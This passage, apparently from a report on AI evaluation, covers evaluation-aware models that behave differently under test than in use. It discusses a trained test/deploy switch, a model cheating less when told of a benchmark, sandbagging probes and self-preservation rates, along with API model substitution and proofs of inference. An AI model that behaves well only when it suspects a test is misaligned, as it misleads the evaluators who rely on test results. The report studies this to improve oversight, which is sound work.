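Suppose both assumptions hold. Each trial is then an independent draw from the same pool as real use, and the model fails each one with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the tester solves

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003.$$

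If a tester sees no failures in 10,000 trials, her 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. For any large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A service that handles a billion conversations could fail 300,000 times and stay within her bound. A bound of one in a billion would require three billion trials without a failure.

Even this bound applies only to the pool she sampled from. Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a kind her tests left out, perhaps in a language she didn't try. The model could fail in every one of them, so the worst-case failure rate is $0.99 \times 0.0003 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0103$, or more than ten million failures in a billion conversations. More trials from the same pool would shrink only the first term.

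She can fix that problem by sampling more widely. But if the model responds to signs that it is being tested, its failure rate in tests will differ from its failure rate in use, and her trials measure only the rate in tests.

### A tie that more tests cannot break

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this problem mathematically. A history $h$ is a record of inputs and actions, and a test $E$ lets the tester see only a finite set of histories. A hypothesis $\theta$ fully describes the system's behaviour by giving the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ of each action $a$ for every possible history, where $z$ is a signal correlated with being tested, such as a stock phrase in the prompt. A hypothesis is verifiable under $E$ if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the tester could observe. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware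 if its behaviour depends on $z$. This definition is broader than the usual one, since a system could meet it without representing anything as a test.

The theorem assumes that the tester sees finitely many histories, that some of the candidate hypotheses can depend on $z$, and that two of them agree on everything the test covers but diverge elsewhere. The test then can't distinguish those two, because both give each action the same probability at every step of the test and therefore give every complete record the same probability.

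The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, so anyone who grants that assumption has nearly granted the conclusion. The result is closely related to Moore's second theorem, with the signal added. A longer experiment can rule out Moore's rival machines, but here the tester could run trials of the same recognisable kind forever without telling the systems apart, so she has to remove the signal.

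Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while a second also tries to save steps and takes the safe path only when it detects enough guardrail. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% and the second in 0.008%. In use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. A tester who relied on the usual statistics would have put the second agent's failure rate below about 0.015%, but its rate in use was more than 3,000 times that.

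The same switch is easy to train into a language model. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to output one label when its instructions said it was under evaluation and another when they said it was deployed. When the instructions were worded exactly as in training, the model chose the right label for every new prompt. When they were reworded, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two thirds of the cases. It had learned to react to particular wording, not to recognise tests in general. The experiment shows that training can produce this switch when the researcher rewards it, but not that training is likely to produce it without that reward.

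#### How much a test may give away

A second result limits how far behaviour can diverge. Let $V$ be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of action, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the information that the signal carries about which of the two the system is in. If tests and real use are equally common,

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}.$$

If the signal carries no information, the system must behave identically in testing and in deployment. But the bound on the difference in failure rates scales with the square root of the information $I$, so guaranteeing a small difference requires a much smaller $I$. To ensure that the rates differ by no more than 0.0003, the size of the earlier bound, a tester needs $I \le 0.0003^2/2 = 4.5 \times 10^{-8}$. This is less than a ten-millionth of the $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ carried by a signal that fully reveals whether the system is being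 tested.

To distinguish systems that act alike under test, Santos-Grueiro proposes recording their activations as well as their actions. Such systems may compute their actions differently, and a tester can tell them apart if their activations have different distributions on at least some of the test histories. This holds mathematically, but a tester who finds a difference still has to know which kind of computation is worrying. Santos-Grueiro accepts that current tools may not be good enough for firm guarantees.

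### Honesty about what a model knows

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, claim an impossibility result about a different internal fact, whether a model is answering from knowledge or making something up. They call a model honest if it answers correctly with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when a question has an answer, and abstains with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when it doesn't. Their example is the question of what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and in another there is no such researcher. A model that receives only the question gives the same mix of replies in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to answer and abstain with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ each, and these probabilities add up to more than 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5.

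The arithmetic is right, but the argument holds the model fixed while changing the world. A real model's training data came from the world it is in, so if the study had existed, the data and the weights might have been different. The same model doesn't need to be honest in both worlds. The theorem mostly shows that a model can't know about things that left no trace in it or its inputs.

Their second theorem concerns a model that learns from a supervisor who rewards its answers but has limited resources for checking them. If checking a claim would exceed that limit, she gives it the same reward whether it is true or fabricated, so the model can't learn from her when to withhold it. This seems correct if the limit is strict. The result would not apply to a supervisor who occasionally exceeded the limit, and it might not apply if the model generalised from claims that were easier to check.

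Mason and Anand's measurements also suggest that text reveals more than the theorem's condition allows. When they asked four open models to rate their confidence in their answers, the models reported more confidence when they were fabricating. As a guide to accuracy, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. They still carry information about accuracy, because reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. Reply length alone had an AUROC of 0.63.

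Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, did better at 0.757. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, checking the most suspicious 30% of replies raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6% when replies were ranked by length and to 90.2% when they were ranked by entropy. Entropy was misleading for invented citations, because the models produced them fluently. This kind of internal evidence therefore helps somewhat, but users of a commercial service can see it only if the provider chooses to report it.

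### How well models tell tests from real use

The theorems don't show whether actual models detect signals of being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about where each transcript came from. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Test suites that models recognise this well are far from the ten-millionth that the formula requires.

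These scores partly reflect how the researchers assembled the material. Every judge rated real conversations written by Claude models as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures its ability to tell, but doesn't show whether it would consider the question unprompted. The method also relies on the model to answer honestly.

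Unprompted recognition of tests can become more common during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% across training. Counts based on what a model writes probably understate recognition, since its written reasoning may leave things out. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because it expressed evaluation awareness too often for the tests to be reliable.

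Anthropic's latest figures draw on the model's activations as well as its output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

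This is the closest a developer has come to claiming that a model represented a particular conversation as a test, which is this report's running example. An outsider still has to rely on the developer's own instruments. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers don't know how to adjust the other test results.

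### Better or worse under test

In a study published on 3 November 2026, OpenAI found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, although suspecting a test might be expected to make them behave better. The news site Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that two researchers compared how six models did in a test of whether they heed warnings and in roughly matched cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

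The researchers attribute the gap to what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, which calls for ignoring such text, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) makes the related argument that awareness comes in several framings that affect behaviour differently, so that a single overall rate is a poor thing to report or suppress.

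A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 supports the concern that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. (Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.) In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a programming environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after she added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. It also tests how the model behaves when told about a test, and the model may behave differently when it works that out for itself.

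Telling models that someone may be watching also affects some models much more than others. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar gave ten models everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. The gap in rule-following between monitored and unmonitored conditions, averaged over 32 values that the rule might require a model to set aside, ranged from about 5 points for some models to about 50 for others.

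### Altering the representation of being tested

Comparing tests with real use can't isolate the effect of recognition, because the two also differ in other ways. Some researchers, including Heidari and colleagues, therefore keep the prompt the same and steer the activations towards or away from the direction associated with being tested. Steering can greatly change what models say. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the open model QwQ showed evaluation awareness on 22.9% of a sample of harmful requests. Steering reduced this to zero in one direction and raised it to 54.7% in the other.

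The effects on behaviour are smaller and less consistent. When Anthropic suppressed such representations in Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the same kind of experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, reporting more cooperation with misuse but limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that suppressing awareness in Nemotron 49B, an open model, left its rate of self-preserving answers almost unchanged, while amplifying awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%.

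These results can be read in at least two ways. Opus 4.6 may have become more willing to help with misuse because it no longer suspected a test, in which case its ordinary test scores make it look safer than it is. Or, as Anthropic suggests, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would also suspect one when real users made such requests. In that case, steering damages a useful ability, and we learn little from it about how the model behaves in deployment.

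Steering may also alter more than its target. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), it reduced a model's refusals on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, from 31.0% to 23.1%, but mentions of being tested only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Intervening on a small set of neurons suppressed the mentions far more at a similar refusal rate, so the steering direction probably acted on refusal directly, at least in part. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) also found signs of entanglement. Steering a model towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did.

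A small effect of steering on behaviour is no easier to interpret. thezvi reports Anthropic's finding that steering reduced what Opus 4.6 said about tests without much reducing its unspoken awareness of them, so its behaviour may have stayed the same because that awareness remained. Steering could also reveal the test to the model. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect changes to their activations, and the best one detected 95.5% of cases with no false alarms. The models needed special training to do this, and detecting the steering did not help them resist it, so for now this is more a caution than an explanation of the results above.

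### Realistic tests, real transcripts and prior odds

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. In the first, a simulator drafts several versions of each step in a test, a copy of the model under test critiques their realism, and the simulator continues with the most convincing version. The second runs the model inside software that imitates the tools programmers use. Both methods made tests harder to distinguish from deployment, but the first can remove only the clues that the copy reports, and it depends on the copy reporting them honestly.

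Some tests will look suspicious to a model however well they are built. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes between test awareness that comes from the environment and test awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes work that nobody currently gives to a model, so a model apparently put in charge of such work has good reason to suspect a test.

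Another reply is that a possible difference between test and use is not evidence of an actual one. Santos-Grueiro accepts this and denies that good behaviour implies deception. Suppose a tester initially thinks a robustly safe model is 1,000 times as likely as one that behaves well only under test. Both would pass her tests equally often, so after any number of passes the odds between them are still 1,000 to 1. The passes are strong evidence against models that fail openly, and ruling those out is most of what testing is for. But her confidence that the model is robustly safe, rather than well behaved only under test, still rests on her initial assumption, which needs support from something else, such as knowledge of how the model was trained.

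The experiments of 2025 and 2026 should lower those odds somewhat, because they show that current models often have the signal the theorem requires and that some models act on it. They don't show anything like the lava agent's switch from near-perfect safety to failing half the time. The OpenAI result also shows that the difference can make a model look worse than it is.

Records of real use avoid the gap between test and use. A billion real conversations without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in a billion, as long as future use resembled past use. But someone would have to recognise any failures in the records, which is hard when they are subtle, and a rare disaster would appear there only after it had happened. The developer also holds the records, so an outsider has to trust that none are missing and that they came from the model she wants to assess.

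## Confirming which model produced an answer

Records of real use are evidence about a model only if that model wrote the replies. Findings from a model's activations are limited in the same way. If an evaluator finds in March that a set of weights represents some conversations as tests, her finding is evidence about a user's conversation in June only if those weights are still running.

### How a service can change without notice

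*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why providers sometimes run something other than the model they advertise. A provider can save money by replacing Llama-3.1-405B with the smaller Llama-3.1-70B, or by quantising the original, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights take up and usually makes little difference to benchmark scores. When its servers are busy, a provider may also pass requests to another version of the model without meaning to deceive anyone. Developers can also update a model without changing its name, and a router can pick a different model for each message.

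A quantised model is the same model as the original for most purposes, but not for claims about its weights or activations. Rounding the weights changes the activations, so a probe built on the original would need to be tested again on the quantised version.

Some resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known commercial models and that appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the replies to a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model on sale. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82%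 right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

Someone checking only one benchmark could easily have missed the Qwen substitution. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini, though it did much worse on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but doesn't prove it.

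### Comparing outputs with a trusted copy

A more sensitive approach compares the whole spread of a service's replies with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set this up as a statistical test. The tester picks some prompts and collects several replies to each, both from the service and from her own copy of the model with the same settings. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which the two have the same token. Let $\bar k_{PP}$ be the average count for two replies from her copy, $\bar k_{QQ}$ for two replies from the service, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ for one of each. The test statistic is

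$$M = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}.$$

Suppose each reply has 50 tokens, and two replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, while two from different sources agree at 9. Then $M = 12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$. If the service were running her model, replies from different sources would agree about as often as replies from the same source, and $M$ would be near zero. To judge whether 6 could be chance, she can randomly split all the replies into two groups and recalculate $M$, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give 6 or more, she rejects the hypothesis that the two sources behave alike.

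The power of a test is its chance of rejecting when there really is a difference. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five open models. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of under $1 per audit, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Together.ai passed every test, even though it was one of only two providers to disclose a change that affects outputs, in its case quantisation. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, as the paper discloses.)

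A provider that expects an audit can make it much harder by using a different model for only some replies. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from Llama models with replies from the models' 8-bit versions. When one reply in five came from the 8-bit version, the test's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, fell to about 5%, the same rate at which it wrongly rejects an honest provider. For smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even without mixing. That is far below the median power in the original study, possibly in part because Cai and colleagues used shuffling, which Gao and colleagues had warned can reduce power compared with drawing fresh samples from the reference.

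Other text-based checks did no better at detecting quantisation. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell a model from its 8-bit version scored about 50%, the same as random guessing. Models asked to identify themselves mostly gave their family name, and a hidden instruction could change even that. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

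#### One query per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed to look like ordinary traffic. The tester sends 100 everyday prompts to the service, once each, and runs each prompt 100 times on her own copy of the model. She scores every reply by how far down its words tend to fall in the copy's list of likely next tokens. For each prompt, she then ranks the service's reply against the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is $r = 0.37$.

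If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the $n = 100$ ranks should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The tester sorts them from smallest, $r_{(1)}$, to largest, $r_{(n)}$. If they were perfectly evenly spaced, the $i$th rank would be $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$. She adds up the squared differences from these values, plus a small constant:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_{(i)} - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

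She rejects if $\omega^2$ is larger than chance would produce 95% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all rates of substitution, from none of the replies to all of them. A test that rejected at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. Against 4-bit versions, the new test scored 0.392 for Gemma-2-9B (the older test scored 0.214), 0.586 for Mistral-7B (0.500) and 0.642 for Llama-3.2-3B (0.625). Against the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the new test scored 0.049, no better than chance. It scored at least 0.858 when the provider had secretly added instructions designed to break the model's safety training.

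Small formatting differences can cause false alarms. In a check of real providers, the older test rejected one company's Mistral service every time because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. When the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to about 21%.

### When no outsider has a copy

Both tests need a copy of the genuine model, and for closed models only the developer has one. Zhang and colleagues instead used the developers' official services as the reference. That is reasonable for catching a dishonest reseller, but it can't check the developer, whose own service is the reference. In trials with substitutions they had arranged themselves, the equality test missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest services. LLMmap missed 5% and wrongly flagged 3%.

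A user can still compare a service with its own past. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the problem as determining whether the model's weights have changed between two dates, whatever the original weights were. The most sensitive way to do this uses log-probabilities, where a service reports them. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a one-token prompt and the log-probabilities of a one-token reply are enough to detect a single step of further training.

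With a change detector, a user could learn that something had changed in May, but not whether the April model was the one the developer had described. An evaluator whose contract lets her keep outputs from her tests is better placed, because she could compare them with the public service's outputs. She would have to use prompts that the provider didn't recognise from her earlier tests.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

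A simpler test is to send the same prompt to the service and to a trusted copy of the model and compare the replies. Random sampling normally makes replies differ even when the model is the same, but a tester can often turn it off by requesting greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Cai and colleagues did this with 100 prompts for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the outputs from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own machines.

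The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then $100 + 0.8$ rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. As Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a change in one token then changes every later token.

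These differences are usually too small to matter statistically. Zhu and colleagues' test found no significant difference when the same model ran on two types of processor. But an honest provider can still fail a test of exact equality because of them, so a dishonest provider that fails can blame them too.

#### What a provider has to log

To recompute the activations behind a past answer, an auditor needs every token that the model processed, including hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. She also needs the exact weights, their number format and a record of which model the router chose. She doesn't have to repeat the random draws, because the text already records their results. If nobody kept the hidden text, she can't recompute the activations, and the claim that the model represented that conversation as a test may never be settled.

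To check that the service chose its tokens honestly, the auditor also needs the sampling method and the state of the random-number generator. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example of a small software difference that can disrupt this check. When only one token survives the filter that removes unlikely ones, the program Ollama takes it without drawing a random number. If the auditor's software draws one anyway, its random numbers will no longer match Ollama's from then on. *DiFR* (2025) reports that generation becomes nearly deterministic when both sides share a seed and a sampling method, so a provider has almost no room to substitute another model's tokens.

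### Commit, run, prove, check

Attestation is signed or cryptographic evidence that a stated program or model produced a result. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights. A common method is to divide the weights into blocks, compute a short code for each, and combine the codes in pairs until only one remains. Changing any weight changes this final code, and no known computer can find other weights that produce the same one. The provider then runs the model and produces evidence that ties the answer to the fingerprint. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the answer can try to check that evidence. There are three main kinds of evidence.

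**Secure hardware.** Some processors have a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip records which program and weights are in that area and signs the record with a key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer. Cai and colleagues found that using this protection on one Nvidia H100 processor running Llama-3-8B reduced the tokens produced per second by 2.88% when handling 64 requests at once and by 15.38% when handling one. The user has to trust the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to tampering. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the method ties providers to particular processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

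**Zero-knowledge proofs.** These show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. They are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a server claims that multiplying a table of weights $W$ by a list of numbers $x$ gives $y$. If $W$ has 10,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 100 million multiplications. But a checker can choose a secret list of random numbers $r$, compute $rW$ once in advance, and then test whether

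$$(rW)\,x = r\,y.$$

This takes about 20,000 multiplications, and a wrong $y$ almost never passes. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which the user's computer checks the server's work with stored projections of this kind. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the user stores 3.3 GB. Zero-knowledge systems combine more elaborate shortcuts to cover the whole network and also hide the weights.

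On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype of such a system, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

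The new system is much faster than an earlier one, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Proving still takes about 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary processing of the same text. A provider could reduce this by proving only some answers, provided that someone else chose which ones after the provider had sent them. Proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the processor time.

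Another obstacle, besides price, is that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks the most likely token, while commercial services use rounded decimals and random sampling. Solberg notes that the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every position. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched the whole-number model. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to customers or accept a looser check.

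Solberg's own system, Sable, takes the first approach and also covers random sampling. It proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, which takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as generating them. The whole-number version of the model had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs leak a little information, however, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

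Song takes the second approach, which leaves the service's arithmetic unchanged and checks random pieces of the calculation against a tolerance. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that these settings are enough to catch common ways of saving money, such as swapping the whole model. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% takes 691 samples in each of three groups instead of 105. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its largest measurements of complete proofs cover small models.

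**Recomputing samples.** An auditor who holds the weights can rerun some of the logged answers and check that the results match the log to within rounding error. If a provider substitutes another model in 1% of answers, 300 random checks have a $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$ chance of including at least one substituted answer. The provider must commit to its records before it learns which answers the auditor will check. *DiFR* reports that anyone can already spot-check open models this way. For a closed model, the developer has to let a third party hold the weights, and everyone else has to trust that party.

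*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a hybrid method in which the server commits to all its activations, then reveals a few paths through the network for the client to recompute. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof with an older system on a 7-billion-parameter model. But the client sees some of the weights and activations, and it checks only the paths it sampled.

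| Method | What the observer must trust | Current cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker and the chip's resistance to tampering | 3% to 15% fewer tokens per second in one test by Cai and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking program | About 72 to 94 times ordinary processing, according to Help Net Security |
| Recomputing samples | Whoever holds the weights, and the completeness of the logs | Roughly one extra run for each answer checked |

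The middle row comes closest to verification in the strict sense, because the observer doesn't have to trust the provider or any company it deals with, though she does have to trust some software. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's team won't promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its running code all describe the same system.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

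If proofs took no extra compute and covered the arithmetic a service ordinarily uses, a user could confirm that the committed weights produced a particular answer from a particular text. If someone claimed that the deployed model represented the user's conversation as a test, the proof would establish which model was deployed. An evaluator's findings would apply to that model if she had examined weights with the same fingerprint.

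A proof could in principle also include the score that a published probe gives the model's activations. The user would then know, without seeing the activations, that they scored 0.8 on a scale meant to detect whether a model is aware of being tested. But the proof would show only that the score was calculated correctly, so she would have no more reason than before to think that the probe measures what its makers say it does.

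*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) criticizes cryptographic and statistical verification more broadly. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem before a computer can check it, and the paper argues that the usual simplifications rest on unexamined assumptions and contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest companies can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public may trust them more because a check took place. For example, a company could validly prove that every answer came from an approved model, but customers would be no safer if the model had been approved using poor tests.

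This is a good objection to treating a proof as a certificate of responsible conduct. It is weaker against the narrower use of a proof to confirm which model produced an answer, because an evaluator needs to know that to tell whether her results apply to a public service. Paris and colleagues want to redirect the field towards a mix of technical and non-technical checks.

### Showing that no other model is running

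A regulator or a rival government may want to know that a developer is running *only* approved models. Suppose two states agree that neither will run models above a certain level of capability without inspection. Each could attach a valid proof to every answer from its approved models while running a more capable one in another building. The hidden model would produce no proofs, and nobody would know to ask for them. Song points out that even for a single answer, a proof shows that the provider has a record of a valid calculation but does not show what any particular processor was doing.

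To rule out other models, inspectors would have to count the chips in each data centre, require committed records of what every chip did and recompute random samples. Even a small gap in the records could leave room for another model. If a state declared 100,000 chips and its records covered 98% of their capacity, the missing 2% would equal 2,000 chips working full time. Anthropic's comparison ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s, so 2,000 H100s could run 250 copies. The gap might just be idle time and maintenance, so inspectors would need a way to tell whether the chips had run another model.

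A secure chip could sign a log of everything it runs, but the state under inspection physically holds the chip and has the time and means to attack it. The inspecting state may also distrust the signature if the chip's manufacturer is based in a rival country. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require either state to trust the other's companies, but they cover only the calculations that a state chooses to declare.

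These limits are still practical, because someone who could watch every processor in both countries would know which models were running. The most important processors are those that neither side has declared, and finding them depends on customs records, satellite images of buildings and power lines, and informers.

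## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Developers sometimes let outside evaluators test an unreleased model, read reasoning that the public service hides, or work on site with a company laptop. What evaluators can confirm depends on this access and on how much time they have. Everyone else must rely on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. The terms for access and publication changed quickly in 2026, as developers came under pressure to accept closer inspection.

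### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box audits partly because white-box access makes rare failures easier to find. An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones might make a model misbehave. If she has the weights, she can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and use this to guide her search. She can also train the model a little further and see whether a dangerous ability it seemed to lack comes back.

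Cen and Alur treat black-box evidence as the minimum. Their case is strongest for commercial services, which contain more than a model. Suppose an evaluator tests a set of weights in her laboratory and gets bad medical advice in 2% of replies. Customers may get it more or less often, because the service adds hidden instructions and filters. Queries to the service measure the combined effect of the model, instructions and filters. Ideally, an evaluator would have evidence from both the weights and the service, since queries alone rarely reveal why a failure happens.

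*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper, proposes three levels of evaluator access. The lowest, AL1, is black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2 is partial access to the internals with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper also treats the time allowed as part of access.

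Even slightly more than the lowest level of access can change how evaluators interpret a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. Apollo suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes before answering. In 52% of samples, the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control condition. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it suspected nothing.

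### Approval before publication

Until recently, evaluators who tested a model before its release usually needed the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required testers to submit their work for written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), testers could publish without approval once a model was out if they had tested the released version independently. OpenAI offers to pay its testers and says payment never depends on the result.

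In June 2026, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR takes no payment for such work. It could query the final model and a "railfree" version, and it received the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

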